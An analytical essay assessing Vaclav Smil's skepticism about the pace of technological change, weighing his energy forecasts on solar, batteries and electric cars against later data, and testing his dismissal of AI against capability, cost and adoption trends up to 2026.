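# Criticisms of Vaclav Smil's technological skepticism and how well it fits AI progress

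## What does Vaclav Smil say about the speed of technological change?

Vaclav Smil, born in 1943, is a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy, technology and the environment. He left Czechoslovakia in 1969, after the Soviet invasion, and spent his career at the University of Manitoba, where he is now professor emeritus. Of his several dozen books, four are most relevant to how fast technology changes: *Energy Transitions* (2010), on how long societies take to switch fuels; *Growth* (2019), on the growth of everything from bacteria to empires; *How the World Really Works* (2022), on the fuels and materials that modern life depends on; and *Invention and Innovation* (2023), on inventions that disappointed. Richard Seymour writes in *Patterning Slowdown* that the World Bank and the CIA regularly hired Smil as a consultant in the 1980s and 1990s. His best-known admirer is Bill Gates, the co-founder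 of Microsoft, who has compared waiting for a new Smil book to waiting for the next Star Wars film. Gates's endorsement on the publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Invention and Innovation*, says, "Even when I disagree with him, I learn a lot from him." According to *The realist* (2018), a profile in the journal Science, Smil forced advocates of a fast switch to clean energy to reckon with how much inertia stands in the way.

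Smil thinks that most technical change is slow and that predictions of rapid transformation are usually hype. Critics answer that this view led him to underestimate solar power and batteries, and AI progress since 2022 is a new test of it. His view combines four claims, any of which could be wrong while the others hold: new energy sources take decades to win a large share of the market; growth levels off, so it is a mistake to extrapolate from its fastest phase; computing has improved faster than other technologies; and celebrated inventions often fail, stall or do harm.

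### New energy sources take decades

Smil made the case most compactly in "Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion", a November 2008 essay for the magazine The American, which Alice Friedemann reprints in *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century*. In an energy transition, one dominant energy source replaces another across an economy. Smil measures the time from when a source comes into use until it holds a substantial share, 20 to 30 percent. Oil took about 50 years from the start of commercial production in the 1860s to reach 10 percent of the world's primary energy (energy as it enters the system, before conversion losses), and another 30 to reach about 25 percent. Natural gas took about 50 years to reach the first share and another 40 to reach the second. Nuclear fission took 27 years to supply 10 percent of the world's electricity, which is a smaller market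 than all energy.

Old machines also stay in use after newer ones spread. By 1939, diesel engines powered a quarter of the world's merchant fleet and virtually every new freighter. Yet nearly 3,000 Liberty ships, the American cargo vessels of the Second World War, still ran on steam.

Smil says that no common process explains the slowness. He attributes it to infrastructure in the case of fuels. The oil industry of 2008 had about 3,000 large tankers and more than 300,000 miles of pipelines, an investment of well over $5 trillion that nobody could replace in a decade or two. He attributes it to habit in the case of engines, because owners know the faults of the old machine and can get it serviced, while a better one may bring surprises. His claim that change is slow therefore generalizes from a fairly small number of fuels and engines. It is persuasive for anything that needs its own pipelines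 and refineries, but it is less clear how far it applies to a product that needs little new infrastructure.

The essay criticized a proposal by Al Gore, the former US vice president, to get all American electricity from renewable and carbon-free sources within ten years. The fossil and nuclear plants that Gore wanted to replace had a capacity of about 870 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor) and ran about half the time. Wind turbines ran about 23 percent of the time, so replacing each gigawatt of the old plants would take slightly more than two gigawatts of wind. Smil estimated that the country would need to build over 1,000 gigawatts in a decade, though his own ratio gives nearly 1,900. The country had been adding fewer than 30 gigawatts a year.

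Besides criticizing Gore's deadline, which was an easy target, Smil made a dated forecast of his own: "barring some extraordinary commitments and actions", no new energy source would take 20 to 25 percent of its market during the next decade. He has wavered on how much such commitments could do. In a letter to Nature in May 2008, quoted by the free-market energy blog MasterResource, he called energy transitions "multigenerational affairs" that neither wishful thinking nor government decree could substantially accelerate. By November he acknowledged that collective determination could bring a world without fossil fuels closer.

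### Growth levels off

The second claim is the subject of *Growth*. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period, so it keeps doubling. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard formula, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K), where r is the starting rate, x the present size and K the ceiling. The growth rate has fallen by only 3 percent when x reaches 3 percent of the ceiling, and by half when x reaches half the ceiling.

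Suppose one quantity starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, while two others grow at the same rate at first but follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000 units.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

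After five years the columns differ by at most about 3 percent, which ordinary errors in the data would hide. Ten years later the unlimited curve is more than thirty times as high as the lowest one. Fitting a curve more carefully to the first five years would not help much, because the forecaster has to estimate the braking term, x/K, which may be invisible in the early data, according to *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*.

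Smil uses Mozart's output to show that growth curves are unreliable guides to the future, above all for complex systems with few data points. Earlier writers had fitted an S-curve to Mozart's cumulative output and concluded that he had used up 91 percent of his creativity by his death at 35. According to *An uncertain growth* (Curtis, 2020), Smil drew four other curves that all fit the same works well but put Mozart's total at age 50 anywhere from fewer than 800 compositions to more than 1,300. Smil also argues that new technologies tend to advance in steps with long plateaus between them, and that enthusiasts mistake the first step for the start of exponential growth.

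Years of steady doubling do not show whether the doubling will continue or is about to stop, though Smil's readers sometimes take only half of this point. *Growth and civilisation*, VoxEU's review of the book, notes almost in passing that nearly everything follows the S-curve, but predicting where it will bend "is a different matter". Even if Smil is right that everything has a ceiling, somebody still has to find each technology's ceiling, and the logistic formula does not help with that.

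Solar panels and batteries follow another kind of curve, the learning curve, in which a product's unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 when the factory has made a thousand costs $80 at two thousand, $64 at four thousand and $51 at eight thousand. The speed of the decline depends on how quickly production accumulates, and a lower cost can attract the buyers who cause the next doubling. Smil usually measures progress per year, and often in physical performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. A technology can seem to improve slowly on that measure while its price falls sharply.

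### Moore's curse

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smil calls the mistake of expecting other technologies to improve as fast "Moore's curse." Gore had said that the price of a given amount of computing had halved every 18 months and that something similar could happen with energy.

In *Moore's Curse*, a later column for IEEE Spectrum, Smil estimates that outside microchips, performance mostly improves by 1.5 to 3 percent a year, and costs fall at about the same rate. American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year over the 20th century, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by about 1.7 percent a year between 1950 and 2010. The speed of intercontinental travel grew faster, by 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of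 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but it has hardly changed since.

In *Invention and Innovation*, Smil puts the usual rate a little lower, at 1 to 2 percent a year, and calculates how it compounds (quoted in Novel Investor's reader's notes, *Invention and Innovation*). Over fifty years, annual growth of 1 percent multiplies a quantity by about 1.6, and 2 percent by about 2.7. In *Tech progress is slowing down* (2023), a Wall Street Journal essay he adapted from the book, Smil gives a rate of 35 percent a year for chips since 1970. Compounded annually for fifty years, that rate multiplies a quantity by about 3.3 million.

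The political scientist Jon Askonas, reviewing the book in *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* for American Affairs, pairs the same 35 percent with a ten-billion-fold gain for microprocessors, but a gain that large in fifty years takes about 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Smil himself counts a gain of more than 10 million-fold between Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, and the chips of 2020. This is still more than the 3.3 million-fold gain from 35 percent compounded yearly, probably because his 35 percent is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant and gives about 40 million over the half-century. His argument holds with any of these figures, since the ordinary technology he compares with chips has not even tripled.

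Some outside research supports Smil. The economist Bryan Kelly and three colleagues analysed the text of American patents from 1840 to 2010 to find when each industry had its wave of breakthroughs. In Smil's summary, only computers and electronics, agriculture, and medical equipment peaked after 1970. Computing differs for a physical reason, as Askonas explains. A chip handles symbols, and engineers can keep shrinking the parts that represent numbers, but they cannot shrink a harvest or a steel beam and still use it for the same purpose.

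Slow growth still matters. In reply to a 2019 article by Smil, R Street's *The golden 2% has created the modern world* points out that income growing by 2 percent a year leaves people seven times better off after a century. It is also unclear where the exception ends. In the IEEE Spectrum column, Smil himself lists photovoltaic cells among the products that progress in chips made better and cheaper, an awkward concession given his strong doubts about solar power.

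Smil's rule that most things improve by a percent or two a year does not by itself predict slow progress in AI, because AI runs on chips, the one technology he exempts from the rule.

In the Wall Street Journal essay, Smil argues that progress in chips is slowing too. Transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms. The performance of the best processors grew by 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, by 23 percent between 2003 and 2011, and by less than 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. For computers, he writes, rapid exponential growth "will soon become history". Yet Curtis reports that in *Growth*, Smil expected computing power to keep rising rapidly by other means, including more specialized chips, which are the kind AI developers use. One of his examples of the slowdown is itself a specialized chip, the GC2, which the British company Graphcore built for AI. It had 23.6 billion transistors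 in 2018, when Moore's law predicted about 60 billion.

Other parts of his argument could still apply to AI. Its diffusion into ordinary use may be slow, because it requires changes in work and institutions, even where capability, as measured by tests, is rising fast. Data centers also need power stations and transmission lines, which belong in his category of slow-changing technologies. Neither point concerns how quickly the systems themselves improve, except that a shortage of electricity could delay their training. Smil has also dismissed AI more directly, but on grounds that have little to do with growth rates.

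### Inventions that disappoint

*Invention and Innovation* examines nine inventions. Leaded gasoline, the insecticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons (the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer) solved real problems but turned out to be harmful. Airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight were supposed to dominate their markets but did not. Travel in near-vacuum tubes (the "hyperloop"), cereals that take their nitrogen from the air and controlled nuclear fusion have yet to arrive, though people have been proposing the tubes for more than two hundred years.

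Nuclear fission is the most useful of these for judging forecasts. Around 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected a thousand American reactors by 2000, and in 1974 General Electric predicted that generation from fossil fuels would end by 1990. By 2021 fission supplied about 10 percent of the world's electricity. Smil calls it a "successful failure" and says the largest single cause of the cancelled orders was slower growth in electricity demand. The reactors worked, but planners had assumed that demand would keep growing exponentially. American electricity generation had roughly doubled in each of the two decades to 1970, then grew by a bit less than 50 percent in the 1970s and not at all between 2010 and 2019.

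Smil picked his nine inventions because they disappointed, so they cannot show how often inventions disappoint, and he says he aims only to remind readers that success is one outcome among several. Askonas objects instead to Smil's explanation of why they disappointed. He began the book in sympathy with Smil but ended by rejecting its argument, because he thinks politics and frightening news coverage held these technologies back at least as much as physics or cost did. Airships are a weak example for him, since he grants that better airplanes would have replaced them anyway. His case is stronger for nuclear power, where Smil also counts regulation and public distrust among the causes, though as secondary ones.

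### "Never been wrong"

Later in *Invention and Innovation*, when discussing the effort to stop burning fossil fuels, Smil warns that it is unwise to attach dates to outcomes. He mostly follows this advice. Seymour observes that he rarely makes predictions and prefers debunking other people's, which makes his record hard to score. Still, in the 2018 profile he boasted to Science that he had "never been wrong on these major energy and environmental issues" because he had "nothing to sell". That claim does not extend to computing. Critics still test him against it, and they can point to his 2008 forecast about new energy sources and a 2010 book in which, as MasterResource quotes it, he listed as a myth the idea "that the future belongs to electric vehicles".

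## Did Smil underestimate solar power and batteries?

Smil badly underestimated how cheap solar panels and batteries would become. But his forecast of market share by a specific date was correct, and some of the enthusiasts who attacked him made worse forecasts. So far, he has also been right that the world would keep burning more fossil fuel. His critics and defenders often fail to address each other's arguments because the critics cite prices while the defenders cite market shares or tonnages.

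### The price of panels

Smil made his most specific solar forecast in *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, a chapter of his book *Energy Myths and Realities* (2010). Al Gore had compared solar power with computer chips, and Smil calculated what that would mean for prices. Solar panels sold for nearly $5 per watt of peak output, so if the price halved every 18 months, it would fall to about 5 cents in ten years. Smil considered this impossible.

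He also explained why the analogy fails. Chips became cheaper because their transistors shrank, and the blank silicon makes up only about 2 percent of a finished processor's value. A solar cell cannot shrink like that because it needs area to catch sunlight. Engineers can make it convert more of the light, but the best laboratory efficiencies were doubling only every 15 to 20 years and would eventually reach physical limits. Smil concluded that over the next ten to twenty-five years unit costs "may be halved or quartered".

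Smil put the price of solar panels at $4.50 a watt at the end of 2009, and even a quartering would leave it at about $1.13. According to the newsletter Uncharted Territories, the world average has since fallen to around 25 cents, and prices in some places outside the United States are 10 or 12 cents. The comparison is a little unfair to Smil, since he used a retail price and other estimates were lower. Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, an optimistic forecast from about the same time, put modules already below $3. But even a quarter of $3 is 75 cents, about three times the later world average.

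Smil was right that Gore's rate was too fast. The price fell from $4.50 to 25 cents in roughly fifteen years, halving about every three and a half years. Still, a price of 10 cents is closer, as a ratio, to the 5 cents Smil presented as absurd than to any price in his own range.

Smil's premise about efficiency was true, but efficiency alone did not determine solar's price. Michael Barnard, an energy strategist, gives a better explanation in CleanTechnica's *What Does Bill Gates' Favorite Energy Guru, Vaclav Smil, Get Wrong?*, from November 2020. He argues that most energy analysts were used to plants that get cheaper by getting bigger. Solar gets cheaper because factories make the same small panel over and over, a learning curve that needs no breakthrough in the cell. The world had already installed about 3 billion panels, assuming about 200 watts each.

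Smil had a stronger argument about the costs of solar power other than the cells. In "A Skeptic Looks at Alternative Energy", his 2012 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he pointed out that a working system also needs frames, inverters, batteries and labor, whose costs "are not plummeting at all". According to his numbers, reprinted in the blog post *The Great and Devastating German Green Energy Folly* (2012), American household solar power cost about 29 cents per kilowatt-hour in sunny climates and 64 cents in cloudy ones, compared with 11 or 12 cents for power from fossil fuels. He was right that panels would become the smaller part of the total cost, and Uncharted Territories puts them at 39 percent for a large solar farm. But the whole farm now costs about $1 per watt, less than a quarter of the price Smil had given for the modules alone.

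This criticism does not depend entirely on hindsight. In January 2012, months before Smil's essay, John Q warned in *Solar PV*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that the latest price drop made any analysis based on data from before about 2010 obsolete. Smil instead mocked solar enthusiasts who take past price declines and "project them forward", in a passage that Behind the Black's *A skeptic takes an educated look at alternative energy* quotes. For panel prices, projecting the decline forward was the better method. Many forecasters also underestimated the decline. *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020) finds that prices fell faster than almost all earlier forecasts, including the International Energy Agency's and an optimistic one its author made in 2011.

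### Batteries and electric cars

Smil was at least as doubtful about batteries. Vinayak and Gurumoorthy (2020) summarize his case with approval in *Vaclav Smil's Perspective on Fossil Fuels and Renewable Energy*. He expected a lithium-ion battery to last two or three years, while other car parts last ten. A fully charged battery would lose about 6 percent of its capacity in a year at freezing point, 20 percent at 25°C and 35 percent at 40°C, which would make electric cars a poor choice in hot countries. These losses apply to a battery that sits at full charge. Carmakers cool their battery packs and hold some capacity in reserve, and they now commonly guarantee the packs for eight years.

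Battery prices fell about as steeply as solar panel prices. Surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF found that the average lithium-ion pack cost more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $115 in 2024. Cheaper packs made it practical to store solar power for the evening, and grid operators and developers added roughly 70 gigawatts of battery storage worldwide in 2024. Yet as late as 2018, Smil told Science that higher-capacity batteries and more efficient solar cells had improved only slowly, according to the copy of the profile at the Center for Jobs. That may have been fair as a comment on capacity and efficiency, but it left out the fall in prices, which was the change that mattered to buyers.

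The idea that the future belongs to electric cars, which Smil called a myth in 2010, has held up well. People bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars sold, though only about one in 25 cars on the road was electric. DeSmog's *Vaclav Smil* quotes his 2010 advice to work on gasoline engines instead and double the American fleet's average fuel economy to 50 miles per gallon.

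Smil's main objection to electric cars was that they would need too much new electricity too quickly. Gail Tverberg's review for Resilience, *Vaclav Smil's "Energy Myths and Realities"* (2010), quotes his calculation. A typical American vehicle would use about 3 megawatt-hours a year, or nearly 4 including losses in charging and storage. For 245 million vehicles, this comes to about 980 terawatt-hours, a quarter of what the country generated in 2008. American utilities had needed fifteen years to add that much, so Smil thought it "exceedingly optimistic" to expect it in under twenty. His objection remains untested because nobody has tried to electrify the whole American fleet at that speed. The arithmetic still looks sound, but it limits how fast the whole fleet can change and is little help in predicting whether people will buy the cars.

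### How fast would solar grow?

In the 2010 chapter, Smil repeated his forecast that no new energy source would take 20 to 25 percent of its market within a decade, worldwide or in the United States. He was right. Wind and solar together supplied about 10 percent of the world's electricity in 2021, and a smaller share of all energy.

The energy analyst Chris Nelder, who admired Smil's data, attacked his use of growth rates in *Watts Up, Vaclav?* (2013). Smil had written that renewables as a whole grew by an average of 2.85 percent a year between 1990 and 2008. Nelder objected that this average included the slow early years and hid the fastest-growing sources. Between 2000 and 2010, electricity from wind had grown by 27 percent a year and from solar panels by 42 percent. Smil had also written that the world added only about 4 gigawatts of solar in 2007, so it was uncertain whether the steep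 part of the S-curve was near. Yearly additions reached 20 gigawatts by 2010 and 29 by 2012.

Nelder was right about the take-off. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar in 2024, about 150 times as much as in the year Smil had found inconclusive. But Nelder also repeated a forecast that illustrates what worried Smil. Another analyst, Gregor Macdonald, had calculated that solar consumption grew by 63.2 percent a year over the previous five years, and he believed it could keep growing that fast. At that rate, solar would pass nuclear power and supply more than 10 percent of the world's electricity by 2020.

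*Energy--"Vaclav Smil is Correct* (2013) excerpts a reply on the website The Energy Collective that called the forecast a fantasy. By the reply's calculation, seven years of growth at 63.2 percent a year would multiply the world's 100 gigawatts of solar by about 31, to about 3,000 gigawatts by 2020. Factories would have to make 1,200 gigawatts of panels in the final year. In 2013 they could make 60 gigawatts and already had trouble selling them.

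The critic of Macdonald's forecast was clearly right. Barnard counted about 584 gigawatts of solar in November 2020, and later counts for the end of that year run to 700 or more, so Macdonald's rate overshot by a factor of at least four. Growth from 100 to 584 gigawatts in seven years is about 29 percent a year, which is very fast for an energy source but less than half the rate Macdonald had extended. World capacity passed 2,000 gigawatts only in 2024. The record on extrapolation therefore doesn't fully support either side. Panel prices kept falling for longer than Smil expected, but the growth rate of solar output dropped soon after Macdonald projected it forward.

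Barnard forecasts that by 2050 the world will be 90 percent of the way to running entirely on renewable energy. He also expected demand for natural gas to slow or decline, while Smil expected gas to lead the next transition. So far demand has been stronger than Barnard expected, and the world used a record amount of gas in 2024.

### Which share should count?

Smil often measures progress by the share of fossil fuels in primary energy. In *How the World Really Works* he notes that decades of German energy policy lowered that share only from about 84 to 78 percent. Iancu Daramus, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics in 2022, accepts the numbers but calls them "highly misleading". About two thirds of Germany's primary energy does no useful work, mostly because engines and power stations lose it as heat, and solar panels that replace a coal plant do not have to supply the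 heat it wasted.

Suppose a country gets all its electricity from coal, and its power stations turn 100 units of coal into 40 units of electricity. It then replaces half of that electricity with solar.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 100 | 50 |
| Electricity from coal | 40 | 20 |
| Electricity from solar | 0 | 20 |
| Total primary energy | 100 | 70 |
| Solar's share of primary energy | 0% | 29% |
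| Solar's share of electricity | 0% | 50% |

The country has halved its coal use, yet coal still makes up 71 percent of its primary energy. That share alone makes the change look much smaller than it was.

The objection is correct, but it applies less to some of Smil's figures than to others. Statisticians can allow for the wasted heat by counting each unit of solar electricity as the energy in the coal that would have been burned to produce it. In the example, 20 units of solar then count as 50, and solar's share of primary energy rises to 50 percent. The oil company BP used this kind of correction in its annual statistics, and its world figures match those Smil gave the Los Angeles Times in 2022. He said that fossil fuels had fallen from 86 percent of commercial energy in 2000 to 83 percent. Wasted heat therefore cannot explain much of why the fall was so small.

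Daramus prefers to measure renewables by their share of electricity. Clean sources, including hydropower and nuclear, generated 38 percent of the world's electricity in 2021. This measure instead overstates renewables' contribution to total energy, because electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses buy. The rest is mostly fuel for engines, boilers and furnaces. If the country in the example also burns 100 units of fuel for transport and heat, solar supplies half its electricity but only 12 percent of its primary energy, or 25 percent with the correction.

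Barnard makes the same point about waste heat, but he unfairly adds that Smil is silent on the subject. Smil's 2010 calculation for electric cars started from the losses in American power stations, which delivered only about 40 percent of their fuel's energy as electricity. He concluded that an electric car on that grid would do no better than a gasoline car at 38 miles per gallon. With solar or wind on the grid, most of those losses disappear, so the same calculation later favors the electric car.

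### Can governments hurry a transition?

The climate campaigner Bill McKibben replied to Smil in 2022, after Smil told The New York Times Magazine that the goal of cutting emissions by 45 percent by 2030 was "delusional". CleanTechnica's *Bill McKibben Responds To Vaclav Smil* reports that McKibben conceded the cut was almost certainly not politically possible, but argued that it could have been. He said engineers had lowered the price of renewable energy by 90 percent in a decade, and that with enough political will a country could build it as fast as the United States built tanks at the start of the Second World War. He argued that earlier energy transitions were slow because nothing forced them to go faster, whereas climate change now forces a faster one.

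The price fall is McKibben's best evidence, because it removes an obstacle that Smil had expected to last. The urgency is weaker evidence, because it shows why people should want a fast transition, but many urgent things still happen slowly. The two men also disagree less than their tone suggests, since Smil's 2010 forecast made an exception for "truly heroic and entirely unprecedented" commitments, which McKibben wants but Smil does not expect to see.

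Scholars debated the historical evidence in the journal Energy Research & Social Science in 2016. Benjamin Sovacool, a professor of energy policy, collected cases of fast energy transitions in the paper "How Long Will It Take?". France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from a few percent in the early 1970s to about 40 percent in 1982. The Canadian province of Ontario got a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none by the end of 2014. Indonesia moved tens of millions of households from kerosene stoves to bottled gas within a few years.

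Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied in "Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons" that such cases are not measured in the same way as the slow ones. Comparing durations requires using the same starting and finishing points and the same scale. France's transition took less than a decade if counted from the government's 1974 decision to build reactors, but the country was adopting a technology that several governments had spent more than twenty years developing. Ontario could likewise rely on reactors and dams when it closed its coal plants.

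In "Examining Energy Transitions: A Dozen Insights Based on Performance", Smil maintained that the global change will be gradual. Sovacool's cases refute the strong version of that view, the "multigenerational" claim in Smil's 2008 letter to Nature, but not the version in his 2010 chapter, which he limited to "large economies" and the world as a whole. Solar power is a harder case for him than any of Sovacool's, because its long development is over and any country can now buy the finished product.

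### More fossil fuel than ever

Smil's fullest recent reply is his 2024 report "Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050". Friedemann's *Vaclav Smil on why there will be no energy transition* reprints extracts. The report's title refers to the midpoint between the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions, and 2050, when many governments have promised to reach net zero. In the first half of that period, fossil fuels' share of primary energy fell from nearly 86 percent to about 82 percent, but their total consumption rose by about 55 percent.

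Smil's defenders call this energy addition, meaning that new sources add to the old ones without replacing them. The description fits even Daramus's figures, which show wind and solar meeting 30 percent of the growth in electricity demand in 2021 and other sources meeting the remaining 70 percent. This is the strongest part of Smil's case. No fall in the price of panels answers it, because the effect on the atmosphere depends on how much fuel is burned.

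He backs it with a list of what remains to be replaced: more than 4,000 gigawatts of coal and gas power stations, nearly 1.5 billion combustion engines, industrial heat, and the four materials he calls the pillars of modern civilization (steel, cement, ammonia and plastics). Most new steel starts with coke, a fuel made from coal, which removes the oxygen from iron ore. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from their fuel. Ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertilizer, is made with hydrogen that comes mainly from natural gas, and plastics are made largely from oil and gas. Cheap solar electricity does not directly replace the fossil fuels in any of these four materials. It could produce hydrogen for steel and ammonia, but industry does this on a very small scale so far, and expanding it would require the kind of expensive, slow-to-build plants that Smil has always written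 about.

One of his weaker arguments in this debate relies on the slow decline of fossil fuels so far. In the 2022 Los Angeles Times interview that DeSmog quotes, he asked how likely it was that the fossil share would go from 83 percent to zero in two decades after falling only three points in the previous two. Zero by 2042 is surely out of reach, but we can infer little about the next two decades from those three points, because a transition that follows an S-curve also starts slowly, as Smil himself explained in *Energy Transitions*.

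There are early signs of change in electricity generation. The think tank Ember found that in the first half of 2025, solar and wind output grew by more than the world's demand for electricity, and generation from fossil fuels fell slightly. But half a year is a short period, and electricity is the easiest part of the energy system to change. It is too early to judge Smil's longest-range forecasts. In the 2012 essay, as extracted in *Vaclav Smil on renewable energy* (2013), he called it impossible to displace the fossil fuel system "in a decade or two—or five". In *Energy Transitions*, he thought it highly unlikely that coal, oil and gas would supply less than half of the world's energy by 2050. Nelder, despite his criticisms, thought that was probably true.

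## Has AI progress since 2022 proved his dismissal wrong?

AI progress since 2022 has proved Smil wrong about what AI systems can do. He wrote in 2023 that AI did well at fairly easy tasks and that its progress would take decades and generations, but AI outpaced that forecast within about three years. It is still unclear whether he was right to doubt that AI would transform society. His claim that the production of food, steel and cement would continue much as before has held so far, though four years is a short test for industries whose plants last for decades.

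Smil has written much less about AI than about energy. The evidence of his views on AI is a chapter on futurism, a few pages in a book about hype, one essay and one webinar.

### What he has said about AI

In the last chapter of *How the World Really Works* (2022), Smil rejects two extreme views of the future, apocalypse and the singularity. The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. Daramus quotes him describing himself in the book as "neither a pessimist nor an optimist". This position commits him to very little about AI itself.

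In an extract from *Invention and Innovation* on the website Big Think, Smil (2023) mocks the idea that AI should by now have taken over all medical diagnosis. Computers had beaten the best players of chess and Go, so people expected IBM's Watson system to replace radiologists, but in January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling Watson and leaving health care. "Apparently, doctors still matter!" he writes. He adds that there were no fully self-driving cars in 2022. That claim was too strong even then, since Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public around Phoenix since 2020. Elsewhere in the book, he concludes that progress in AI "must be measured across decades and generations" and that its successes on "some relatively easy tasks" leave a much larger realm of intelligence well beyond machines.

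Smil's essay *Innovation with grains of salt*, which the Swiss bank Pictet published in 2024, is his most direct attack on AI forecasts. He calls most media coverage of AI "supernaïve hype" and says it makes exaggerated claims about medicine and energy look cautious. He doubts that language models will bring "fundamental transformations in society, crime, or politics". He invites readers to list what would matter most and ask what AI will do about it in five or ten years. His own list is the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development of Africa and the end of malnutrition. He asks what is left, if AI will not help with such things, besides personalized rejection letters and cartoons in the style of Picasso.

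Smil was milder by February 2026, when he told a webinar held by the Spanish foundation Bankinter that AI was in an early phase of hype, like personal computers and the internet before it, when people promise total transformations that later turn out to be partial. According to the foundation's written summary, he said nobody yet knows which uses will survive. Asked which uses deserve scarce energy, he put health and long-term care, including diagnosis, first and reducing food waste second. He had never said that computers could not assist doctors, only that they had not replaced them. Still, his emphasis had changed noticeably, since he had earlier used Watson as his example of failure.

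In these remarks, Smil makes separate claims about how capable AI would become, how much it would change society, and whether it would change the physical processes that keep people alive.

### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

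Doubling at that speed means a tenfold increase in a year. At 2 percent a year, which Smil considers normal outside computing, a tenfold increase takes 116 years. The comparison is loose, because an hour of task length isn't a unit of output like a ton of corn, and a system with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. Most of the tasks are also software work with answers a program can check. Even with reasonable allowances for these limitations, a tenfold increase would not take generations.

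The word "easy" is now the weakest part of Smil's dismissal. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and for more than a century and a half the best mathematicians could not prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof can still go wrong in two ways: the theorem may not be the one claimed, or the code may contain a hidden, unproved assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both within a day by using two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis and by running the proof through several separately written checkers.

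In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the proof contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He is also writing a guide to it for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His November 22 draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. The machine-checked proof was therefore complete before mathematicians had an account of it that they could read through in the ordinary way. The proof shows that AI's successes are not limited to easy problems, though Alpöge guided the work and one theorem is little evidence of how well Claude would run a hospital ward.

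Smil's point about S-curves defends him better than his remarks about AI do, because steep progress up to 2026 could still be the early part of an S-curve. In that case progress should eventually slow, but there is little sign of that so far. METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

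Prices have changed even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. For one PhD-level science test, the cost of reaching 75 percent was about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it was 0.04 cents, a much faster fall than the average. The paper also reports how many times faster AI's price fell than the prices of other technologies. The last column shows the yearly falls this implies if those multiples are treated as ratios of continuous rates.

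| | How many times faster AI's price fell | Approximate yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI, for a fixed benchmark score | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

Smil exempts computing from his rule of slow improvement, but AI has improved even faster than computing. If the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing, cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the fall, and most of the rest must come from better methods and smaller models. Even if Smil is right that chips are approaching physical limits, that may tell us little about AI in the near term. However, the figures measure the cost of matching an earlier score, and developers can spend more than ever to reach a new one.

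### Society, crime and politics

Smil did not say what would count as a "fundamental transformation", which makes his claim hard to refute. He also gave AI five or ten years from 2024, so the claim cannot be fairly judged before 2029.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Stewart also reports that AI plays a growing part in mathematics publications, a very different use from writing rejection letters.

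Frequent use doesn't imply transformation, though, because someone can consult a chatbot every day and still do much the same job for the same employer.

Smil's skepticism has held up on crime so far. Stewart's newsletter links to Epoch AI data showing that the number of cyber incidents has stayed flat since Anthropic released its model Fable 5. However, cyber incidents are only one kind of crime, and the average damage per incident could have risen.

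AI has become a subject of political debate, but there is little evidence that it has changed how politicians win elections or govern.

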